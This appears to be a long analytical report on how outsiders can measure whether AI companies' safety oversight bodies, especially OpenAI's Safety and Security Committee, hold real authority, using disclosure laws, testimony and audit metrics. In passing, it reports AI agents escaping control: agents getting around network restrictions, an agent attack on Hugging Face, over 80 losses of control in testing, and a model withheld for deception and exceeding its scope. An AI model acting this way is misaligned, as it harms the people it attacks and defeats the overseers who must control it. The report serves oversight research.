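Evaluators may also avoid asking for things they expect a company to refuse, just as agencies may have avoided taking weak applications to the US surveillance court. A list of what the evaluator wanted before negotiations began is therefore a better baseline than its actual requests. METR's October proposal is a public example that an assessor could compare line by line with what OpenAI allowed. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so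 its report should provide unusually good data.

The second measure is how many days each request took. A six-week pilot has about 30 working days, and Transluce's pilot spans Christmas and New Year. If each request takes ten working days and depends on the answer to the last, the evaluator can complete three rounds of questions. At two days each, it could complete 15. The assessor should include requests that are still open, because an average of completed requests leaves out the slowest ones.

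Another useful measure is the share of known incidents that the overseer found and the company did not report. Suppose the company lists 30 safety incidents, and the overseer searches the logs before reading the list and finds 12. If eight of those 12 are on the list, there are 34 known incidents in total, and only the overseer reported four of them, or 12%.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many incidents neither side has found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The company's list contained eight of the overseer's 12 incidents, or two thirds. If the list contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 45 in total, and 11 remain unknown to both sides. Because the overseer found only 12 incidents, the total could plausibly be anything from 34 to about 85. The estimate will tend to be too low if both sides notice the same conspicuous incidents and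 miss the same obscure ones.

When an overseer discovers only a small share of its findings itself, the company may be candid, or the overseer may be seeing only what the company shows it. Searching the company's logs helps distinguish the two, because a candid company should already have disclosed most of what the overseer finds. An overseer that can't search the logs can't make this comparison, so it can infer little about the company's honesty from a low share.

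The last measure is the share of redactions with a stated reason. A useful reason names the category of information removed, such as customer data, while "confidential" explains very little. The evaluator should say whether the missing text affected a conclusion. The assessor should also count evidence that the company kept out of the report and staff statements that it declined to confirm.

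## How outside observers can obtain the evidence

An overseer inside the company can count refusals, findings and requests from the original records, but outside observers have to reconstruct them from public documents, legal proceedings and people who are willing to talk.

| Channel | Signs it reveals best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports and system cards | Review time, access | The company chooses what to include |
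| Court testimony | Changed decisions, dissent | It covers only what the parties are arguing about |
| Subpoenas | All five, in principle | Only officials and parties to a lawsuit can use them |
| Shareholder inspection | Blocked or changed decisions, recorded dissent | It mostly yields formal board records |
| Whistleblowers | Dissent, neglected findings | One person may have seen only part of the story |
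| Journalism | Dissent, review time, decisions that went around the body | Readers cannot question unnamed sources |
| Dates of tests, approvals and releases | Review time | Dates do not show how much work people did |

### How far to trust each channel

Company reports are the easiest evidence to get, and they are most reliable on details that someone else could contradict. For example, a company is unlikely to lie about when an outside evaluator received a model, because the evaluator also knows the date. Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust than praise for its own procedures. Specific claims are also better evidence than general ones, because they are more likely to break the law if they are false. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statement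 was reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that the safety board reviewed a model on 3 March could break that rule much more easily than a claim that the company takes "a rigorous approach".

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model blocked by the safety board usually has none. A complete collection of a company's system cards could therefore show no refusals even if the board had refused several models.

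Court testimony is usually better evidence than a press statement because witnesses speak under oath, and opposing lawyers can question them and confront them with emails from the time. For instance, testimony has given outsiders a rare look at the work of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But a trial often takes place years after the events and covers only the points in dispute. The assessor also has to separate what a witness saw from what a lawyer suggested in a question.

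OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their shareholders can inspect company records for a proper purpose under section 220 of the state's corporation law. Investigating possible wrongdoing by directors is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspecting it. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and can normally get only a fixed list of formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. To get anything more, they must show a court a compelling need.

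Board minutes could reveal refusals, conditions and split votes. The papers given to directors may be even more useful, because they show whether a safety committee saw test results or only management's summary. An internal review group would appear in these records only if its work reached the board. A shareholder who obtains the records might not be able to publish them, because the company can insist on confidentiality. While a company is private, most outsiders cannot become shareholders.

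Whistleblowers can describe things that leave no formal record, such as an objection that a manager persuaded someone not to write down. SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to certain people, but the bill's official digest, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), does not include journalists or independent assessors among them. An assessor should therefore never assure a source that SB 53 protects their conversation. The assessor should also ask what the source saw directly and whether any dated document supports it.

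Journalists can protect a source and compare several accounts before publishing. Newspapers, for example, first revealed that OpenAI had shortened its testing windows. But ten outlets may repeat a claim from a single newspaper, so an assessor should trace each claim to its origin and count it once. The press also reports failures more than successes, because a board that quietly holds back a launch rarely produces a story.

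Observers can find dates without an inside source. Suppose an outside evaluator received the final version of a model on 2 March, the safety board approved it on 9 March, and the company released it the next day. The evaluator would have had at most a week to influence the approval. If the company had announced the launch date in February, the board also could not have stopped the launch without public embarrassment. The approval date is the hardest of these to find, because SB 53 requires developers to publish the release date but not the date anyone approved the release.

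An assessor can also compare release dates with changes to a company's safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and disclose the change a few weeks later. Anyone who had kept the earlier version could see the sequence afterwards.

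### What subpoenas produced in California

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, so it should be the strongest of these channels. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he announced a lawsuit accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards.

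The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the state, the company answered the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the investigators learned almost nothing about the five signs, because messages to outsiders about an incident do not normally record who objected inside the company or what a safety committee decided.

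The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An assessor could ask how many of those incidents reached an oversight body, and how many led to a repair that somebody else verified. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so the incidents may range from trivial lapses to serious intrusions.

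No court has tested these allegations. California makes them "on information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but does not know them first-hand. At least one point is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to the chronology OpenAI published in August, its responders found the link themselves after a new alert on 19–20 July.

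The first reports include no public reply from OpenAI to the subpoena allegation. Johnson (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that CyberScoop had asked the company for comment, but the article contains no response. The Los Angeles Times quoted only earlier statements, in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its safeguards and isolating its tests better. Those statements address part of the charge of carelessness, but not that of withholding evidence. A company may have proper grounds for withholding documents, such as legal privilege or an overly broad request, and OpenAI may yet argue this in court.

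After two months of investigation, the largest US state had apparently not obtained the internal record. An outsider with no legal powers is unlikely to do better by asking for documents after an incident. Relying on information that companies must publish every year is more realistic.

### What the current rules require

No current American or European rule for advanced AI seems to require a company to publish how many decisions its overseers blocked, how many dissents they received, or how many findings remain open.

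| Rule | What the public gets | What goes to officials or stays in the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, whistleblowers' reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar disclosures | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | The full audit and the auditor's working papers |
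| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Summaries, where they help to reduce serious risks | Full reports on each model, which go to the EU's AI Office |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Nothing specified | Auditors' reports to a board committee |

SB 53's main disclosure rules, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" and the review of safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. A company could do all this without revealing whether its safety board had ever stopped anything.

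If a California developer redacts one of these documents, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. That helps an assessor measure access. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries would help fill the largest gap in most coverage estimates, but SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests.

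California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents reviewed by officials is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These yearly reports could show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but not whether anyone inside a company had warned of them. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

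Under the 2025 drafts of two other California bills, the state would approve private bodies that certify developers (SB 813), and AI auditors would enrol with the state (AB 1405). Neither draft was designed to produce counts of refusals, dissents or open findings. An assessor should check the current status of both bills before relying on them.

New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 both rely mostly on what developers disclose about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law borrows many of its core duties from those two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two do not.

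The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit rules for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

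The auditor's report could reveal several of the five signs. It must explain any material departures from the law's requirements, which might include releases that skipped a promised review. It must describe the information the auditor examined, which shows how much access the auditor had to the raw records. It must also assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for the company's controls. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing real authority. A thorough auditor could include counts in the assessment, although the Act does not require them.

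A less thorough auditor could give a ceremonial board a clean report. The auditor mainly has to determine whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the framework the company wrote for itself. If that framework requires a safety board to review every release, the auditor can confirm that the board met each time without asking whether it changed anything. Michael Power found the same pattern in British auditing.

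The developer publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. As the Act is worded, even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy. The developer can also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing copies, which protects secrets but makes it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. Developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

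The EU's Code of Practice gives officials more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a report on each model, including why they consider the risks acceptable. The Code does not require them to count how often their overseers disagreed.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

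Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) makes both the internal team and the committee responsible for seeing that "any issues" are "remediated". This commits companies to remediation more clearly than the disclosure section of SB 53 does. But the quoted commitments set no deadlines and don't require companies to publish anything. The Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

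Outsiders can learn even less about a separate federal arrangement. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed to let the government review advanced models, but the administration does not plan to publish the terms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). So an outsider who hears that the government has reviewed a model can't look up what the review should have covered.

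Outsiders may be able to use state laws to obtain evidence that the laws don't themselves require companies to publish. California and Illinois both require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they write for themselves. If a company adds a promise to publish its safety board's refusals, dissents and open findings, the law then requires it to keep that promise. An investor, customer or employee who wants this information could ask the company to add a paragraph promising it to the next version of its framework.

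### How New York City's bias audits went missing

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them (about 5%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

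The missing audits do not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software but give its scores different weight, so that only one needs an audit. If no audit can be found, the employer might have no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have hidden the page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

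The audits that employers did publish also looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had reason not to publish them, because the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day and a discrimination lawsuit could have cost much more.

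New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but applicants could rarely know whether an employer was using a tool the law covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide. Audits of the hiring tools could also differ in depth, because the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes.

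AI safety rules could fail if a company has to report reviews only of "significant" decisions and decides privately which ones are significant. To avoid this, every company above a size threshold should have to file a return in one public register, even if it has nothing to report. The return should list the types of decision the company left out and explain why. A missing return would then plainly be a violation, and outsiders could dispute the exclusions.

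### A one-page annual disclosure

The oversight body should fill in the one-page form below, because management could choose definitions that exclude awkward cases. Management would be able to add a comment. The top of the form would name the body, the version of its charter in force, and the rule for deciding which decisions are consequential. The last column shows an imaginary company's answers.

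| Line | What to report | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consequential decisions that the company proposed or took, by type | None | 40 |
| 2 | Decisions within the body's scope | Line 1 | 12 of 40 |
| 3 | Decisions the body reviewed before they took effect | Line 1 | 10 of 40 |
| 4 | Refusals; delays; approvals with conditions; withdrawals or rewrites before a ruling; unchanged approvals | Line 3 | 1; 1; 2; 1; 5 |
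| 5 | Times the company went ahead despite a refusal, delay or unmet condition | Refusals, delays and conditional approvals in line 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | People who dissented in writing | Everyone who took part in reviews | 4 of 25 |
| 7 | Dissents answered in writing before the decision; dissents that changed the outcome | All written dissents | 4 of 6; 1 of 6 |
| 8 | Dissenters still employed two years later; other reviewers still employed | All dissenters; all other reviewers, over several years | 7 of 10; 40 of 50 |
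| 9 | Findings with verified closure; findings withdrawn; findings still open | Findings open on 1 January, plus new or reopened ones | 9; 1; 10 of 20 |
| 10 | Serious findings past their deadline; age of the oldest | Serious findings still open | 2 of 4; 310 days |
| 11 | Qualified reviewer-hours | Items that needed examination | 1,200 hours for 300 items |
| 12 | Reviews that ended within five working days of the planned start or launch | Line 3 | 3 of 10 |
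| 13 | Requests for raw information that the company met in full, by kind of access | All requests, including open ones | 15 of 20 |

Without its denominator, each number could be read too favorably. This body intervened in half of its reviews but in only 12.5% of the consequential decisions. Lines 2 and 3 also show that two decisions within its scope took effect before it had reviewed them.

Some of the figures must balance, as in a company's accounts. The counts for the five outcomes in line 4 must add up to the ten reviews in line 3, so the body should count each review once, under its strongest outcome. In line 9, the company began the year with 12 open findings and gained eight, and all 20 must appear as closed, withdrawn or still open. Ten were still open at the end of the year, so the next year's form must begin with ten. If it began with seven, an outsider could see that three had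 disappeared without knowing what they were.

The form cannot show whether a condition was trivial or a dissent was right. It should also allow a short note on any major intervention the company has already made public, because one long delay may reveal more than the rest of line 4.

### Trade secrets, security and frank discussion

Companies will object that rivals could learn from these figures. The counts contain no technical detail, but with ten reviews a year, a competitor might guess that the one model refused was the one that missed its expected launch. Reporting three years together would make that harder, but it would also hide changes over time. A board that intervened five times in the first year, three times in the second and never in the third would report eight interventions in 30 reviews, and so would a board with the same counts in the reverse order. A company could publish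 the three-year total and have an auditor state whether the yearly rate had risen or fallen.

The security objection applies mainly to findings the company has not yet fixed. If a company reports four serious unfixed weaknesses, attackers learn that the weaknesses exist, but not where they are. Delaying publication gives the company time to fix them, but customers and investors may meanwhile make decisions without the figures. The delay should have a fixed limit, such as 12 months, because if the company had to publish a finding only after fixing it, any finding it never fixed would stay secret.

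The most difficult problem is that publishing a number changes what people are willing to write down. A manager who knows that line 7 will become public may ask colleagues to raise objections in person instead. Reviewers may record a serious finding as an "observation" to keep it out of line 9. Wright and colleagues describe a similar incentive for "deliberate ignorance" in New York, where an employer that never audited its hiring tool had no embarrassing result to disclose.

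An auditor could read the minutes, dissents and findings in confidence and publish only a signed statement that the counts are accurate. Members could then write frankly without expecting their words to be published. The public could not judge the evidence for itself, and would have to trust an auditor whom the company probably chose and paid. The statement should therefore say which records the auditor read, who selected them and what the company withheld. The auditor should also interview some of the reviewers alone and ask whether they raised any objection that year that nobody wrote down.

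## Combining the indicators, with two worked assessments

Most assessors will have good evidence on some indicators, bad evidence on others and none on several. Scoring each indicator and averaging the scores hides how much the indicators depend on one another.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a company is about to release a dangerous model. To prevent this, the oversight body must receive the decision before the release, see the evidence of danger, have time to understand it, persuade management to change the plan, and make sure the change lasts. If it manages each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it prevents about 33% of such releases (0.8⁵). If the company then restricts access so that the body sees the evidence only 10% of the time, it prevents about 4% (0.8⁴ × 0.1). Averaging the five figures would understate this loss, because the average falls only from 80% to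 66%.

In practice, the steps are not independent. Members who can search the logs will also understand them faster, and an engineer may tip off a body that has no access. The product is therefore no better a score than the average, but it shows how one very weak indicator can cancel out four good ones.

Looking at access first makes sense because it affects what the other figures mean. If a body finds 10% of the serious problems and the company fixes 90% of those, the body's work leads to fixes for only 9% of all serious problems. If a body finds 70% and the company fixes 60% of those, the total is 42%, even though the company fixes a smaller share of what the body finds. Unanimous votes also mean little if the members never saw the test that failed.

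Limited access to information does much less to weaken evidence that a body actually intervened. If a board delayed a launch for six weeks over a failed test, it had enough information and influence on that occasion, even if management usually tells it little.

### Marking findings as shown, contradicted or unknown

An assessor can give each indicator one of three marks. "Shown" means there is good evidence that the indicator is present, preferably from someone who would suffer for getting it wrong, such as a witness under oath. "Contradicted" means there is good evidence that it is absent. "Unknown" means the evidence gathered so far does not settle the matter.

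Each mark should cover only what the evidence covers. Testimony that a committee delayed two releases is not evidence that it influences training runs, or that it influenced releases after the witness spoke. A power written in a charter needs its own line, so that nobody counts it as evidence that the body has used that power.

An unknown should not count as half a point or automatically count against the company. A company with impressive figures has a reason to publish them, so silence is slightly suspicious, but it may have other causes. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later he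 testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. The published extract of his testimony gives no dates for the requests, but if either came before the interview, his silence had concealed evidence in the committee's favour.

The assessor should also note why something is unknown, because a company's refusal to answer a direct question deserves more weight than information that is missing because nobody asked for it.

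### Reading the signs together

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Few blocks, rich access, many early changes | Management takes the body seriously and adjusts its proposals | Drafts from before the review |
| Few blocks, thin access, few early changes | The body is ceremonial, or never learns enough to object | Whether it asked for more access, and the reply |
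| Few blocks, rich access, very little time | The body is overloaded | Which records its members opened |
| Many findings, rich access, few verified repairs | The body understands the problems but cannot get them fixed | What happened after missed deadlines |
| Many blocks, thin access | The body withholds approval to get information, or objects for show | Whether approvals followed once it had the evidence |

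Suppose two boards each review 15 releases and refuse none. One searches the company's logs itself, and nine of the 15 proposals changed after it asked questions. The other gets a slide presentation two days before each meeting, and no proposal has ever changed. Only the first board's approvals are reassuring, even though both boards have the same refusal rate.

The second board may still have capable members who would object if they knew more. A second review of a few past approvals, with the original test results, could show whether this is so.

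### When a sign becomes a target

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If investors start to favour companies whose safety boards block 10% of proposals, companies will put forward proposals just so their boards can block them.

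| Display | Figure that improves | Second sign that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers submit a plan they never meant to carry out, so that the board can refuse it | Intervention rate | The refusal cost nothing, because the plan had no budget, staff or customers |
| Reviewers file objections to minor wording | Dissents per review | Hardly any objection leads to a finding |
| Reviewers split one easy problem into ten findings | Closure rate | Serious incidents continue at the same rate |
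| The company opens a review early but sends the main results on the last day | Length of review | Access records show when reviewers first opened the results |
| The company hands over a million files with no index | Share of requests met | Reviewers have seconds for each file and find almost nothing themselves |
| Management narrows the definition of a consequential decision | Coverage | Incidents come from decisions the body never saw |

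The most useful pairs of indicators are those where faking one makes the other worse. A company that gives its reviewers more files than they can read improves its record on access but increases their review load. It also helps if different people keep the two records. For example, managers who exaggerate the length of a review may not control the server logs that show when reviewers opened the files.

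If companies know which second sign an assessor will check, they may learn to fake that too. The assessor can instead choose the checks at random after the year has ended. Suppose there are six possible checks and time for two. A company that has faked one sign has a one in three chance of facing the check that exposes it. If it has faked three, each exposed by a different check, the assessor has an 80% chance of catching at least one.

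A company that gives its board the logs, enough time to read them and the power to delay important launches has created most of what real oversight needs, even if it only wanted to look good on every indicator.

### What OpenAI's committee may do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was at first only advisory. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee under Kolter, and Sam Altman left it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it, "along with the full board", oversight of launches and the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Company leaders would brief it on safety tests for major releases. OpenAI (2025) again said the committee could delay a release.

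The committee's position became part of a legal settlement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

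According to Not For Private Gain, there were 20 concessions. They make the committee part of the Foundation's board and let it require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a model's release. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so the main benefit of the agreements may be that OpenAI can no longer quietly take those powers away.

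Not For Private Gain's report comes from lawyers at two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. OpenAI had also subpoenaed one of the lawyers, Nathan Calvin, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. But the lawyers go through the agreements item by item and credit OpenAI with keeping several, so their report is a better guide than a general denunciation.

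The committee's scope is the weakest part of its formal authority. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", the contract containing the approval right, or the board resolution setting out the committee's powers. Public descriptions of those powers also differ. Kolter said the committee could "request delays", the agreements refer to approval, and *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a news report on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, credited the committee with the final say over new models. A company can turn down a request, but it cannot proceed without an approval that its contract requires. An outsider can't tell whether the committee must approve a training run or can only request a delay.

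OpenAI's policies do not settle whether internal use of a model needs the committee's approval, so an assessor should ask the company. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, while the newer framework mostly covers models released outside the company. The Preparedness Framework also predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to require safety measures.

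### Two delays out of how many releases?

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

This sworn testimony is the best public evidence of the committee's authority, although Kolter was describing his own committee, at a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit had real control. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so an outsider can't judge how much the delays set OpenAI back.

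To judge how often the committee intervenes, an assessor needs to know how many releases it could have delayed. Counting only main models, OpenAI had eight launches between September 2024 and the testimony: o1, GPT-4.5, o3 (launched with o4-mini), GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Adding coding versions, smaller and open-weight models, and products such as Sora and ChatGPT agent brings the total to roughly 25.

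| Assumption | Out of 8 launches | Out of 25 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two formal requests count | 25% | 8% |
| "Many other times" means four more launches | 75% | 24% |

The first row is safer to use, because "many" is vague and several delays may have affected the same model. The range is only a rough guide to the intervention rate, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which launches the committee reviewed. Even so, a ceremonial body that objected in 1% of reviews would have less than a 3% chance of intervening twice in 25 reviews.

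The figures fall sharply if the count also includes training runs, internal uses and changes to safeguards. If releases make up a quarter of OpenAI's consequential decisions, the two formal requests affected between 2% and 6% of all consequential decisions. The committee may have influenced some of the other decisions, but Kolter's testimony about releases does not establish whether it did.

The testimony also covers nothing after May 2026. OpenAI has since launched the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6 Astra, and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. These launches came during a much more difficult period for the company, so the earlier rate may no longer hold.

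### Who sits on the committee, and who helps it

At the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021. He also joined the committee and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

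*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The committee is probably more independent than the Foundation's board as a whole. In 2024 its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all three have stayed, two of the committee's five members (40%) now sit only on the Foundation's board, compared with two of the Foundation's 11 directors (18%).

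Whether a director serves on one board or both does not settle whether they are independent. Financial interests also matter. *OpenAI Report Card* names D'Angelo among the OpenAI insiders with personal equity in Cerebras, and says Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. A stake in a supplier could give a director a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, but it does not show how D'Angelo has voted.

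Christiano seems less likely to approve proposals out of trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who expects to disagree with the company has more reason to investigate. Christiano also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a fair standard for his committee too.

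A footnote to his appointment says he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his job as a technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it does not prevent him from reviewing OpenAI's models for the committee.

It is unclear who does the committee's detailed work. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. At the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers,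 so his answer doesn't prove the committee has no help.

If the committee's five members each spent one eight-hour day a week on its work, they would have 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time employee. Reading the agents' messages from the Hugging Face incident alone, at one minute per message, would take them 29 weeks. They must therefore depend on other people to read for them.

In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. Those teams know the systems well, but they work for the company that the committee oversees. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of these teams, Preparedness, in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the disbanding as fact, but an assessor should mark it as unknown until better evidence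 appears.

### The committee's part in the events of 2026

OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings or consulted it before testing resumed on 7 July. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times, but no court has ruled on that allegation. 凤凰网 reported that, as of 10 September, Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his position.

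The committee's part in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is just as unclear. On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI would not release the model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

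Cancelling a flagship model the day before the annual developers' conference probably hurt OpenAI, so if the committee insisted on it, that would be the strongest evidence of the committee's authority so far. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee. Jackson's description of the decision as "seemingly unilateral" does not clarify the committee's role either, because he is objecting to a private company deciding without the government.

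The committee may have refused the release, managers may have cancelled the model because they expected a refusal, or managers may have cancelled it for their own reasons, since several investigations were under way and they had the model's test results. The news came 19 days after Christiano joined, which is consistent with a stricter member making the company more careful, but it also followed months of incidents that would have had that effect on almost any company. A dated note to or from the committee would help separate these explanations. Without one, the cancellation is evidence that OpenAI was cautious, but not that the committee has authority.

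OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September. This was a substantial intervention, but it is not publicly known whether the committee asked for it, approved it or heard about it later.

OpenAI's recent descriptions of its safety work do little to clarify the committee's role. In September the OpenAI Foundation wrote that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". That sounds broad, but it doesn't name any decision that needs the committee's consent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by stage of a model's life, from research to release, and none of its headings refers to the committee. OpenAI's November agreement with Transluce is more specific, since under it the committee receives Transluce's full report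 and any disputes over access.

The committee's authority extends well beyond releases if it controls either of two new OpenAI procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. An assessor should ask who approves the documentation and who may give the order.

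### The verdict on OpenAI's committee

| Sign | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power to stop a release | Shown | Two states' agreements provide for it, though the contract is unpublished |
| Coverage | Unknown | OpenAI promised briefings on major releases, but the committee's reach over training and internal use is unclear |
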